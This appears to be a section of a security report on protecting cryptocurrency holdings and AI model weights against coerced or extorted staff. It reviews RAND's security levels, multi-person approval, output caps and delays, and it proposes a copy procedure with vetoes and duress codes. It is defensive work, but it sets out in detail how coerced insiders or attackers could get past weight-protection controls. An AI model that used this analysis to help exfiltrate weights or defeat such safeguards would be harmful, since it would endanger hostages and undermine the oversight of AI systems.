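Ordekian and colleagues recommend multi-signature wallets, partly because a victim can plausibly claim to be unable to transfer the funds. They warn that these wallets are harder to set up and may make it easier to lose the money by accident. That risk depends on whether the wallet has spare keys. If each key has a 2 per cent chance of being lost in a year, independently of the others, the owner of a single-key wallet has a 2 per cent chance of losing the funds. With a 2-of-2 wallet the chance is about 4 per cent, because losing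 either key is enough. With a 2-of-3 wallet, which has one spare key, it is only about 0.1 per cent. This calculation leaves out any mistakes that the extra complexity could cause.

### A delay that somebody can cancel

The most direct evidence for any defence in Ordekian and colleagues' study concerns delays. In two of the 105 cases, victims started a transfer under duress through an exchange, a company that trades and stores cryptocurrency. The exchanges held transfers for 24 hours, and the victims flagged the transfers in time to stop them. Two cases are not many, but both victims kept their money even though they had done what the attackers wanted.

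Möser and colleagues designed a similar protection that needs no exchange. They proposed adding a "covenant" to Bitcoin, a rule attached to coins that limits where the next transfer can send them. With it, an owner could build what they called a vault:

1. The owner sends coins to the vault, which has a vault key for withdrawals and a separate recovery key.
2. Anyone with the vault key can start a withdrawal, but it appears publicly on the blockchain and the coins stay locked for a set period, such as 100 blocks. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so this is roughly 17 hours.
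3. During the wait, anyone with the recovery key can cancel the withdrawal and redirect the coins, which go back under the same rules.
4. If nobody cancels, the withdrawal goes through.

If a thief steals both keys, the thief and the owner can each cancel the other's withdrawals, so neither can get the money out. With a 100-block wait, the owner might have to cancel about 525 times a year to keep the coins from the thief. A wait of 1,000 blocks, or about a week, would cut that to about 53, which is why Möser and colleagues favoured long delays.

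A vault can protect against coercion better than a bank's time-delay lock in one respect, because genuine withdrawals can be rare. Someone with long-term savings may open a vault only twice a year, so any other withdrawal is suspicious. MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults* describes a "watchtower" service that could monitor the blockchain and react during the delay. With such a service, a frightened person would not have to raise the alarm.

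A cancellation key also restores the veto that each keyholder loses when a wallet has more keyholders than it needs signatures. If each of the other three people in a 2-of-5 wallet could cancel a transfer during the delay, any one of them could stop a transfer signed by two people under coercion.

But the design is meant for stolen keys, and it works less well against a gang with a hostage. The gang can order the holder not to cancel, and can threaten to hurt the hostage if anyone else does. It can also wait out the delay. A 17-hour delay is far longer than the 40 minutes near Le Mans, but the magistrate's kidnappers held her for about 30 hours. Möser and colleagues acknowledged that a thief could blackmail the owner by offering a share of the frozen money. They thought that having to communicate would expose the thief to investigators. That is true of somebody who has quietly copied a key,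 but kidnappers have already accepted that risk, as Balland's did when they contacted his colleague.

The recovery key therefore needs to be with someone the gang isn't holding, who will cancel a withdrawal even when the owner begs them not to. Few people would do that to a friend, but a company might if its contract required it to cancel every unscheduled withdrawal until the owner had visited its office alone. This would protect the money but, like remote release, it would protect the hostage only if the gang knew about the rule beforehand.

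Hacking Distributed's *How to implement secure bitcoin vaults* (2016) argues that attackers are less likely to attack if they know they won't get away with the money. This deterrence argument is reasonable, but nobody has been able to test it properly on Bitcoin, which still doesn't fully support such vaults. Casa's *Why bitcoin needs covenants* counts more than 15 proposals over a decade, and *Bitcoin Vault Covenants* lists four designs still under debate. Ethereum, a rival network with a more flexible programming language, can already enforce such rules.

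### Spending limits

A spending limit lets one key move a small amount and requires more signatures or a longer wait for anything larger. Suppose a holder with €1 million can send up to €5,000 from a phone in any 24 hours. A gang that stays for 40 minutes can take €5,000, and one that holds the family for 30 hours can take €10,000, or 1 per cent of the total. Like the Irish limit on employees' access to cash, a spending limit caps the loss even if the victim obeys every order.

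Holders can get much the same effect by keeping most of their money in a different wallet. Three people interviewed by Ordekian and colleagues recommended spreading funds around, and one victim had stopped carrying large amounts. A small balance may also attract less violence. Another victim was paying in a pub when a man saw the bitcoin balance on the victim's phone, stabbed the victim and ran off with the phone.

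Even with a limit, the gang has a reason to stay if it thinks the holder can raise the limit. Any increase should require another person's approval and take effect only after a delay.

### Why a decoy proves nothing

A decoy wallet holds a small sum and opens with its own PIN or password, so a victim can hand it over and claim there is nothing else. It resembles a duress code, except that it is meant to satisfy the robber without calling for help. Some deceptions work. Ordekian and colleagues list fictitious means of access among the usual reasons attacks fail, but they don't say how many attackers were fooled or what attackers did to victims they caught lying.

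Nobody can prove that they have no other wallet, although they can prove that they hold a particular key by signing a message with it. A private key is only a number, which its owner may have written down or memorised, and no complete register connects keys with people.

Suppose a gang thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its victim has a hidden wallet, and the victim opens a small one. If everyone with a hidden wallet would show a decoy first, a small wallet is exactly what the gang would see either way, and its estimate stays at 80 per cent. If only half of them would, the estimate falls to 67 per cent:

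0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.67

Decoy wallets become less convincing as they become more common. A gang that still thinks the victim probably has more money has a reason to continue the violence, and the victim cannot end it by telling the truth. Leaked records could make this worse by showing that the decoy wallet holds much less than the victim owns.

The people who suffer most may be those with nothing hidden. Attackers often only assume that someone owns cryptocurrency. *Crypto : une famille séquestrée dans le Pas-de-Calais pour obtenir une rançon* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that the men who held a family near Lens in September 2026 were after a former cryptocurrency professional. Such a person might honestly open a nearly empty wallet, and it would look just like a decoy. Ordekian and colleagues suggest wallets that can produce false proofs of having no funds, but robbers who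 heard about that feature would stop believing true proofs too.

Shared keys have a milder form of the same problem. A holder can often show that the coins at a particular address need two signatures, but can't show that the second key is out of reach. An outside company that holds the second key has an advantage over a relative or a safe-deposit box because it can publish its rules. If one rule is that it never signs on the day of a request, robbers could read that themselves rather than take the victim's word for it.

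## Do security plans for AI model weights allow for coerced staff?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training and, as with a bitcoin key, anyone who copies them can use them. The usual framework for protecting weights treats extortion of staff as a serious threat from attackers at least as capable as organised criminals. However, it mentions extortion in only one of its stronger protective measures, which appears only at the highest of its five levels.

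The framework comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 in senior posts at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats.

### What a thief gets

RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, along with the work of collecting the data and improving the algorithms. The thief still needs computers to run the copy, but running it at the time cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and may be able to infer it from the weights. The stolen copy would run without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. If the model could help somebody do serious harm, people outside the company would suffer much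 of the harm from the theft.

A company may never notice that its model has been stolen, because the original stays on its servers and works as before, whereas a bank eventually finds that its vault is empty. RAND, citing leaks of models from Meta and Mistral, reports that by 2024 at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly.

The remedies that reduced losses in earlier cases don't work on copied model weights. The Northern Bank replaced its notes, which made the stolen ones harder to spend, but training a new model doesn't stop the stolen one from working. In Kimmage, the police let a gang member collect the cash and then recovered all of it. With weights, they would have to reach the file before anyone duplicated it, and a drive that writes 500 megabytes a second can copy a terabyte in about 33 minutes.

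This would make the choice that the Killester managers faced much harder. An AI company with a dangerous model might have to weigh the hostages' lives against an unknown number of other lives, rather than against a sum of money, and might have to decide overnight with a gang on the telephone.

Weights are easier to protect than a vault combination in one way, because nobody can memorise them. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are also easier to protect than a model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to remember. A gang that holds an engineer's family still has to send the engineer to a computer that can reach the weights, where the company's controls can work.

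### Five classes of attacker

RAND lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get at the weights, from exploiting old software to a military takeover. It sorts attackers into five classes by the size of their operations and defines five security levels, each meant to stop the matching class. The experts also helped rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each class was to succeed with each method.

| Attacker class | Rough limit of one operation | Bribery | Extortion | Armed break-in |
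|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4. Leading state-level groups, standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5. The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 4 |

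A score of 1 means an attack has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, a 4 means 60 to 80 per cent, and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. The experts therefore thought a crime syndicate was unlikely to succeed with an armed break-in but likely to succeed with extortion. Bank robbers in the 1870s made a similar judgement when they stopped attacking safes and targeted cashiers instead.

An attack counts as successful in these scores if it brings the attacker any closer to the weights, so 60 to 80 per cent is not the chance that a syndicate would get them. The scores also assume an average technology company with only basic security, and describe the most capable attackers in each class. RAND calls the scores a rough "center of mass" of expert opinion, and says most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The experts' views on human and physical threats varied widely. Only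 two of the 32 experts were insider-threat specialists, so the extortion scores may depend on a handful of well-informed opinions.

Bribery and extortion get the same score in every class, which is reasonable for a company where one employee can reach the weights alone. But RAND assumes basic security without a two-person rule, so the scores don't measure how much such a rule would help. The two threats should differ more once a second person has to approve access.

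When RAND assigned protective measures to security levels, it treated a score of 1 as infeasible, although a 1 can mean a chance of nearly one in five. RAND also warns that many attempts raise the overall risk. If each attempt by a small-time criminal had a 10 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁵).

A coerced insider also doesn't fit neatly into the third class, which covers outside groups with money and skills but no access, and employees with access but far fewer resources. A gang that coerces an employee has its own resources and the employee's access. It may not need much technical skill, because the employee can supply that. RAND acknowledges that attackers can combine methods, and that scoring each method separately doesn't capture this.

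### What the extortion entry covers

RAND's entry on extortion covers threats of physical, legal and financial harm, as well as pressure on the target's friends and family. The tactics range from hiring a local criminal to kidnapping and torturing relatives, so it clearly includes tiger kidnapping, though it doesn't use the term. States have the most leverage because they can put people in prison, but "even minor criminals can find out where a person lives" and threaten to stab them.

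That remark seems hard to reconcile with the score of 1 for the two weakest classes. The likely explanation is that threatening someone is much easier than using the threat to steal the weights. A lone criminal would have to threaten somebody with the right access, know what to demand, and find a use or a buyer for several terabytes of weights. The scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to take the risk.

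The evidence in the entry is thin and concerns coercion by states. It consists of an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families, and reports that China has threatened and coerced exiles around the world. Neither example involves an AI company or a commercial secret. They show that threats to families can turn trusted people, but not how often this would work on an engineer.

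The closest case to a coerced keyholder appears under a different heading, military takeover. According to RAND, armed soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup and held resisting employees at gunpoint. Those employees were in much the same position as the night staff at the Securitas depot.

The entry also describes a slower kind of coercion, in which the attacker creates the leverage. The attacker persuades an employee to do a small favour that breaks the rules, such as copying one file, then says it was a serious offence and threatens to report it unless the employee does more. The employee may have weeks to tell somebody, whereas a hostage's parent has a few hours to decide, and the company can make it much easier or much harder for the employee to come forward.

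### Insider programmes

RAND recommends a formal insider-threat programme from level 3 upwards. Under it, the company checks the background of every employee and, every six months, extensively screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour and recognise attempts to recruit them.

The best argument for this training comes from a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking material out of their workplaces. In almost 40 per cent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That makes the training useful, but less so against a gang that seizes a family overnight, because the employee has only a few hours in which to look worried and good reason to hide it, as the two Northern Bank keyholders did.

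One part of the programme could help a blackmailer. RAND suggests telling staff that the company will "aggressively prosecute" any tampering with sensitive files, whether deliberate or negligent. This may deter a willing thief. But an employee who has been tricked into copying one file is afraid mainly of the employer finding out, and the warning increases that fear. The company could reduce the blackmailer's hold by promising lenient treatment to anyone who reports an approach early, even after a first mistake. RAND recommends an easy way to report any security risk to the company's leaders, but without such a promise.

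At level 4 the programme has two tiers. Employees with access to the company's internal systems come under rules comparable to the US government's rules for people who handle classified data. Those with direct access to the weights come under something like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. This includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND also suggests occasional integrity tests, but says it is unclear how well they predict behaviour.

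Most of this is meant to find unreliable people, so Bunn and Sagan's objection to relying on vetting at nuclear sites applies here too. Help from counterintelligence agencies is more promising, because they might learn of a plot before anyone is kidnapped, as the police did at Magherafelt in 2009.

Several other measures in RAND's lists work whether or not the employee is willing, although none of them mentions coercion:

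- At level 3, several people must approve any full copy of the weights, and an outside team tests the system using real employee credentials.
- At level 4, neither one person nor a pair can physically reach the weights without further approval, and any communication that doesn't match a known type of use raises an alert.
- At level 5, nobody can work with the system alone.

The test with employee credentials is especially useful, because a computer can't distinguish a frightened employee from a crooked one. RAND doesn't say how many employees' credentials the testers should get. If they have only one set, the test shows what one coerced employee could do. Two or three sets would show whether a gang with several hostages could get further.

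The level 4 rule on pairs is stricter than ordinary dual control, which lets any two authorised people in. The rule would have mattered at the Northern Bank, where the gang coerced exactly two people. Like remote release, it helps most if the further approval comes from somebody off site.

Level 4 also requires clear instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access, including to the FBI if a senior member of the organisation is involved. This partly addresses the problem of rank, because a junior employee who gets a strange order from a coerced executive would know whom to call outside the company.

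### Bodyguards at level 5

At level 5, RAND says that senior officials and everyone with access to sensitive materials should have counterintelligence support and physical protection, such as security guards, to keep them safe and make them "less likely to be threatened or extorted". This is the only measure in the detailed lists for levels 3 to 5 that mentions extortion.

The measure protects "individuals handling sensitive materials" but doesn't mention their families, even though the extortion entry does. It also calls for "other means" of keeping staff safe, which a company could read as including protection for their families at home. But a guard who follows an engineer to work leaves the engineer's home unprotected, and tiger kidnappings normally begin at the home.

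Protecting employees' homes would be expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one guard on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If 50 employees had access, the company would need about 210 guards to put one at every home, before allowing for holidays or illness. With 20 employees, it would need 84. Cutting the number of people with access therefore makes it cheaper to protect them all and leaves fewer families in danger.

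Starting this protection only at level 5 seems inconsistent with RAND's stated method. RAND says it placed each measure at the lowest level meant to stop attackers who could feasibly use the attack it guards against. Extortion scores 4 for crime syndicates, which level 3 is meant to stop, so measures against extortion should start at level 3. RAND also says that it adjusted the levels after consulting experts, and cost is a plausible reason for leaving bodyguards until last. Lower levels also give some protection by requiring approval from several people and limiting what staff can copy.

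Irish banks had a procedure for staff whose families were being held, and an agreement with the police on what would happen next. A company could also give staff a duress code, or a phone number that someone trained will answer at night. RAND's detailed lists for levels 3 to 5 include no such measures, though the government guides on insider threats that they refer to may. Cost doesn't explain the omission, since these measures are relatively cheap. An alert at level 4 could therefore reach a security team that has never considered what to do if a gang is holding the child of the employee who triggered it. The obvious response to a breach, locking the account and confronting the employee, might put the child in more danger.

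### Secrets that fit in a person's head

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), extends the framework to the techniques and know-how that companies use to build better models. It lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new, and draws on a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts and on follow-up interviews. Three of the 20 experts specialised in attacks that work through people.

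The participants rated human intelligence threats, meaning attempts to recruit, trick or pressure people, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. This is much higher than in 2024, when bribery and extortion both scored 1 for the two weakest classes, but the new rating covers a broader category, whose main examples are employees who let something slip in casual conversation or at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include former employees and social engineering (tricking staff into helping) among the methods that even amateurs could use, but they don't mention extortion. The finding is good evidence that experts worry about people more than about software, but not that they think an amateur could coerce an engineer into stealing something.

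The entry on extortion is short and mostly repeats the earlier one, including the trick of luring someone into a minor offence. The threat is different, though, because a coerced engineer can describe a training technique from memory but has to go to work to copy the weights. Some techniques take only about half an hour to explain. The attackers would not have to get past a second keyholder or a lock, so the crime would be more like the Northampton robbery of 1876, in which the gang forced the cashier to reveal a combination.

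Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend two-person access to the most sensitive insights at level 4. This rule can control who opens a document or enters a room, but it can't stop someone from repeating what they already know.

The main defence they propose is compartmentalisation, which divides the research so that each person learns only part of it, much as split knowledge divides a vault combination. By level 4, no single insider should be able to obtain a complete set of insights, and at level 5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This limits what a gang can force any one person to give up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that the strictest version is particularly hard for AI companies, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

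Level 5 also includes living quarters on site, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work. Staff who live inside a guarded compound would be much harder to seize at home, but their parents, and perhaps their partners and children, would still live elsewhere, where a gang could threaten them. Few researchers seem likely to accept these conditions unless they think the danger is very great.

The experts disagreed about how much of this is worthwhile. Some with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. Both groups largely agreed on the need for security and on the drawbacks of measures that would slow research, but disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed those drawbacks for a particular company.

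### Benchmarks that nobody has to meet

Both sets of levels are voluntary. RAND describes its own as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and expects companies to adapt them. In 2024 it noted that several AI companies had published policies that tie security to how dangerous a model is, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It said such policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures, and offered its levels as a rough blueprint.

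A company could put in place everything the blueprint lists up to level 4, including nuclear-style screening and constant monitoring, and still have no plan for an employee who comes to work under orders from kidnappers. Outsiders who hear that a company has reached level 3 or 4 should therefore ask separately how it would handle a coerced employee.

The upper levels also take a long time to reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that secure buildings and vetted staff can take years to arrange, and that levels 4 and 5 may need government help. A plan for hostage cases would be much quicker to put in place. The company would have to agree a procedure with the police, set up a number to call, and tell staff that nobody will punish them for using it.

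## How could multi-person access to model weights be made to withstand coercion?

A gang that coerces every approver it needs can get the weights unless someone it hasn't reached can stop the copy, or the data leaves too slowly to be worth waiting for. RAND's measures include both kinds of protection, though RAND wrote them mainly to stop dishonest employees and hackers. Only the level 5 measure on bodyguards mentions threats or extortion, so how the others would work on coerced staff is an inference from what they require.

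### If two approvers are coerced

Suppose a gang has coerced two people with authority over the weights, as the Northern Bank gang did with its two keyholders.

At level 3, each full copy of the weights, for example to a new data centre, needs approval from "multiple people", including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. RAND doesn't set a minimum number. If two are enough, a gang that coerces two people can get a copy approved only if one of them is the executive. Twenty people make 190 possible pairs, and only 19 include a particular executive, so the rule makes most pairs useless to a gang. But it also makes the executive an obvious target, and a junior approver may simply do what the executive asks. Adding a third approver who reports to someone other than the executive would help with both problems.

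RAND also limits the number of people who can copy the weights to 20. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 may run their own code on them through an interface with capped output. A researcher in this last group can't hand over a full copy quickly, even under threat. This may be the best protection for staff at level 3, because most of them couldn't do what a gang would want.

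Level 4 requires further approval before any pair can reach the weights, which would stop the two from getting in. But this rule covers only physical access, so it would not stop two people who can approve a copy over the network.

Level 4 also requires a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that controls access to the weights. RAND explains that an attacker who had taken over several employees' devices could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. The wait should also help against coercion, because other people can see the change and block it. However, the Northern Bank gang held one family for about 24 hours, so kidnappers could wait out a day, and a change proposed on a Friday evening might go through before anyone saw it. It would be safer to count the wait in working days and require someone uninvolved to confirm that they have read the change.

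At level 5, nobody can work with the system alone, but two coerced people could still supervise each other. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that builds on RAND's level 5, similarly requires two specially vetted people to be present in protected areas. It says that dual authorisation reduces the risk from a "single-actor compromise", but a gang that coerces both people has compromised two actors. Similar rules protect the master signing key of the internet's naming system, and IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy v3.7* warns that multi-person control depends on good personnel security. The company could improve the rule by choosing the second person at random on the day. With 20 eligible people, a coerced employee would have a 1 in 19 chance of being paired with the gang's other victim.

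Level 5 also bans any way of recovering a lost key. Experts told RAND that some staff, in legal or operations departments for example, may have "break glass" access that bypasses the normal controls in an emergency. One coerced person with such access could defeat all the rules that require two people. The ban removes that person's power, but it also means that the data is lost forever if the key is lost. It does not address the coercion of people who hold working keys.

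The most promising measure is one of RAND's two options for storing weights at level 5. The company would keep the weights in sealed, tamper-resistant devices that can run and fine-tune the model but can't output the weights. RAND says that no individual or group could then access the weights except through limited, predetermined interactions. Coercing more people would therefore not help a gang. But RAND knew of no working version in 2024, and had not settled how a company would copy weights from one device to another. If copying required approval from several people, a gang could coerce them instead.

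### What a gang could take in a day

An output rate limit caps how much data can leave the system that holds the weights, and it also works when everyone in the building is under threat. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

RAND gives example limits on data transfers. At level 3, a server might return no more than 400 kilobytes an hour to researchers. At level 4, hardware such as low-bandwidth cables keeps the total data sent across all connections each year below, say, 5 per cent of the size of the weights. At level 5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any route, including discs and paper.

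For a model whose weights take up 1 terabyte, the limits work out as follows:

| Limit | Average per day | Time to take all the weights | Time to take a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 9.6 megabytes | 285 years | 28.5 years |
| 5% of the weights a year | 137 megabytes | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 1.6 gigabytes | 20 months | 2 months |

Kidnappers held the French magistrate for about 30 hours. In that time, a gang could extract about 171 megabytes under the 5 per cent cap, which is less than 0.02 per cent of the weights. RAND doubts that even 1 per cent would be useful to a thief, though it says this may change.

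The last column matters because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND points out that a model can still perform well at 4 bits per weight, and that in models built from many specialised parts, a quarter of the weights might be enough to give dangerous capabilities. If the company stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief who combined the two reductions would need only a sixteenth of the file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that thieves who can retrain the model afterwards could manage with about 1 bit per weight, which would also be a sixteenth of the file. At that size, the 5 per cent cap would hold for only 15 months. RAND recommends assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the real size, and preferably less.

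The level 5 figure is loose for a model of this size, because it allows as much data out in a month as the 5 per cent cap allows in a year. Level 5 also keeps the earlier rules, so the looser figure matters mainly for discs and other things people carry out. RAND requires several people to approve each removal, on media that can hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. But a gang could coerce those people, and ten such discs would hold a tenth of the weights. A company with a 1-terabyte model would do better to set the limit as a share of the model's size.

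Individual quotas also offer less protection as an attacker gains control of more accounts. RAND suggests that a researcher might get 1 gigabyte of output a month, with no more than 50 accounts receiving a quota. Two coerced researchers would need more than four years to take a tenth of the weights, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only two months. The company therefore also needs a cap on the total output from all accounts.

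The company may also keep copies in several places. If each copy has its own 5 per cent cap, an attacker who can take data from ten of them could collect a tenth of the weights in about ten weeks instead of two years.

### Who can get around the cap?

A company sometimes has to move all the weights at once, so it needs an authorised way past the cap. Thiergart and colleagues propose using encrypted physical media for transfers too large for the cap. A technician could also change the cap itself, for example by replacing a slow cable with an ordinary 10-gigabit one, which would let 1 terabyte leave in about 13 minutes.

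A cap therefore shifts the danger from the researchers who use the model to the people who approve copies, carry drives and maintain the network. This is still an improvement, because fewer people hold these powers and they use them less often. But a company that protects only its researchers would leave the more likely targets, such as network technicians, exposed. Raising the cap should require at least the same approvals and wait as making a full copy.

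### One copy request, step by step

Suppose a company needs to copy the weights to a new data centre. The procedure below combines RAND's rules with the remote release, delays and vetoes that can protect vaults and cryptocurrency. Nobody appears to have tested the combination.

1. An engineer requests a copy for the new data centre. The system accepts the request only if the team building the site has already booked a copy in its own schedule.
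2. Three people approve it from three different company sites: an engineer, a security officer and an executive. They can't approve it from home.
3. A wait of three working days begins, which nobody can shorten, including the chief executive.
4. The system notifies five employees who had no part in the request, chosen at random from a larger pool. Any one of them can cancel it, and nobody can overrule them. The engineer would have to start again.
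5. If nobody cancels, the system makes a copy that only the hardware at the new data centre can decrypt.

At step 2, each approver can enter a duress code. The wait then begins as usual, but the code alerts a team trained for hostage cases, which contacts the police. When the wait ends, the request fails with the same message as an ordinary cancellation.

A gang would have to coerce all three approvers and hold their families for three working days. It would also need a booking from another department, or a way to misuse a genuine one. Even then, five people the gang had not reached could cancel the copy, and the approvers wouldn't know who those five were.

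Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that three coerced people all comply quietly about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). Suppose also that each of the five reviewers has an even chance of noticing that something is wrong. They would all miss it only 1 time in 32, which cuts the gang's chance of success to about 2 per cent:

0.9³ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.023

That figure is too optimistic if the reviewers all look at the same convincing paperwork. If they always notice or miss a problem together, the gang's chance is 36 per cent, so the company should give them different things to check. One could ring the data centre while another asks the finance department whether the new machines exist.

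The reviewers will sometimes cancel genuine requests. If each did so 2 per cent of the time, about one genuine request in ten would fail. A company that makes ten copies a year could tolerate that. Occasional mistakes would also help protect a coerced approver, because a cancelled request would not show that somebody had used the duress code.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends revoking access quickly as one defence against insider misuse, and Thiergart and colleagues would suspend access when signs of risk appear. This is right if someone has stolen a password, but in a hostage case the company should be able to stop the weights from being copied while the account still appears to work.

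Publishing part of the procedure would help, as with a bank's time lock. RAND's level 4 treats details of the security system as sensitive, and Anthropic made redactions to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. But a company can announce that there is a wait and a veto without saying who holds the veto or how the alarm works.

### What the experts disagreed about

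RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

The sceptics have a point about how much a cap would restrict use. For a 1-terabyte model, a cap of 5 per cent a year allows about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 250 words of plain text, shared among everyone using that copy. A busy commercial service would need far more. But *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that text compresses much better than model weights, so a company could compress the model's answers and set a tighter cap without cutting off its users. It also suggests that the most capable models could answer only short, size-limited questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before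 sending out an answer.

A cap is easier to justify for a model that the company uses only for its own research, because fewer people need its output. RAND and Thiergart and colleagues both note that a cap depends on the weights being much larger than the output people need, so it could fail if much smaller models became dangerous. A cap also doesn't protect secrets that staff can explain aloud.

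The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others called that unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests resolving this by giving people safer interfaces instead of removing their access. That seems right for coercion too, because a gang gains little from threatening someone who can use the model but can't copy it.

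There was overwhelming agreement on confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted while a computer is using it. In RAND's version, the chip creates a key that it never releases, and it decrypts the weights only for approved, digitally signed code. A coerced administrator could not simply read the weights out of memory. The gang would have to coerce the people who approve and sign code, so those people should have the same wait and veto as the people who approve copies.

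The technology was not ready for general use when RAND wrote in 2024, and the versions on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, relied on a separate processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs still did not protect against physical attacks. This matters because a coerced data-centre technician has physical access to the machine. Companies can't fix this quickly because new security features take years to design into a chip.

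### What companies have adopted

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two-party authorisation for access to model weights and had introduced "preliminary" caps on data leaving the secure systems that hold them. These were among more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic wrote in an accompanying report that the first version would almost certainly not be perfect. The cap is more useful than two-party authorisation against a gang that has coerced both parties, but its value depends on the rate it allows and who can change it, and outsiders can't judge either from the announcement.

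A draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further. It would put the systems with direct access to the weights in isolated enclaves, each within a single building, with hardware limiting how much data can leave. Their task force included security staff from leading AI companies and aims to make it possible for companies to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, but taking part did not commit a company to adopting the draft.

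### What the rules would cost

The three-day wait could be dangerous in an emergency. Under the American NIST standard that Thiergart and colleagues build on, organisations should consider the risks of dual authorisation where public safety requires an immediate response. One person should therefore be able to shut down a model or cancel a transfer at once, but nobody should be able to release a full copy quickly. If a data centre burns down, the company can switch to a spare copy that it approved in advance. RAND's level 5 is stricter and forbids breaking security rules even when the system is down.

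Research would also slow down. RAND says that many existing tools for debugging models and studying how they work give full access to the weights, so they would break its level 3 rules. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside the enclaves, so researchers would have to get their code tested and signed before it could access the weights. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites could exchange large amounts of data only on physical media. In a separate report on the government's role, RAND warns that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation. These are serious drawbacks, but they come mostly from isolating the weights and capping output. The wait and veto on full copies would disrupt work much less, because a company rarely needs to make a full copy.

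Remote work is harder to reconcile with the procedure. An approver at home may have a kidnapper watching them, while one at a company site at least has colleagues and guards nearby. Thiergart and colleagues would allow access from several cities, but only through offices built to the same physical standards as the data centre. A company could let people write and plan at home but require them to come in to approve a copy. Few people would have to make the trip, and they wouldn't make it often.

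State attackers are a more serious problem. A criminal gang would struggle to hold three households for three days, but a government can keep an employee's relatives in prison for years. It loses little by waiting, and it may not want a full copy at once. RAND says the most capable states can run operations that last several years, which is long enough to take a tenth of the weights under the 5 per cent cap. At 400 kilobytes an hour, the same theft would take 28.5 years, by which time the model would probably be worthless. A company worried about states therefore needs a much lower cap than one worried about gangs. It should also watch for small, steady losses, because a slow theft may not involve a large request that someone could veto.

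An attacker may already control two approvers' computers, and could then approve a request without kidnapping anyone. The approvers wouldn't enter a duress code because they wouldn't know anything was wrong. Calls to the data centre, vetoes and hardware caps would still work. This makes them more worthwhile than measures meant only for hostages, because hacking is much more common than kidnapping.

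Attackers could also demand access to a model instead of a copy of its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access meant for an outside contractor. A coerced employee might be able to open an account that gives attackers such access, and none of the rules on copying weights would apply. The company could close the account once the hostages were safe, but it could never recall a copy of the weights.
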